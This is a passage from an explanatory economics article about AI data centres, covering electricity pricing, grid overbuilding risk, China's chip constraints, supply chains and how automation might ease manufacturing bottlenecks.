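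Much of the anger is about electricity prices, which data centres can raise or lower. Suppose a power system costs $10 billion a year to run and sells 100 terawatt-hours, so the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. New data centres then buy another 20 terawatt-hours a year. If the system has spare capacity and its annual costs rise by only $1 billion, the average price falls to 9.2 cents. If it needs new power stations and lines that cost $4 billion a year, the average price rises to 11.7 cents.

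Governments can make data centres pay for the extra lines and power stations they need. But governments still have to guess how much electricity the sites will use, because developers often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. If a grid company builds for the full request and the developer never installs the computers, other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment. The IEA recommends better forecasts, based on more information from technology companies.

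### Power without enough chips in China

Unlike the United States, China has been limited more by chips than by electricity. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and can build power stations and long-distance lines quickly, but American export controls have restricted its purchases of the best AI chips since 2022.

China's largest data centres have much less computing capacity than the largest American ones. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba's site in Zhangbei had the capacity of about 66,000 H100 chips in September 2025, and Amazon's New Carlisle site reached about ten times that capacity six months later. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same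 work.

Abundant power partly makes up for inefficient chips, because a company can run more of them, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. The American boom depends on foreign factories too. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, point out that Asian companies manufacture most AI chips and that much server assembly also happens abroad. China is also an important supplier of materials for power electronics. A country trying to automate its whole economy could face similar shortages of gears or machine tools if it couldn't import them.

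### How an automated economy would differ

People still build data centres and run most of the factories that supply them. Full automation would help most in those factories. For example, if robots let a transformer factory with a three-year backlog run 160 hours a week instead of 80, it could make twice as many transformers, and a new customer would wait 18 months instead of three years. The factory could do this without a new building, provided it could get enough copper and steel.

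Automation would not remove manufacturers' fear of building too much, because a turbine maker with a robot workforce would still lose money on a factory that nobody needed. The loss would be smaller if robots made the factory cheap to build, and the owner might be able to use the robots elsewhere. Governments could also reduce the risk by guaranteeing orders, as they did in wartime.

Data centres can also take resources from the rest of the economy, an advantage that a whole economy would lack. In the first quarter of 2025, US private fixed investment grew at an annual rate of 7.1%. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that computers, software and related equipment contributed 7.6 percentage points of this, so all other investment together fell slightly. Investment in both housing and business structures declined. A data centre developer can outbid a hospital for a transformer, but if every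 industry wanted to double its capacity, manufacturers would have to make twice as many transformers.

The boom is a poor test of when owners give up old plant, because AI data centres mostly provide services that no older plant was supplying. The replacement of their own chips may be a better test. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and owners of the boom's first sites will soon have to choose between replacing them and leaving them running. If electricity is still scarce, an owner could scrap old chips that still work to free some of it for better ones.
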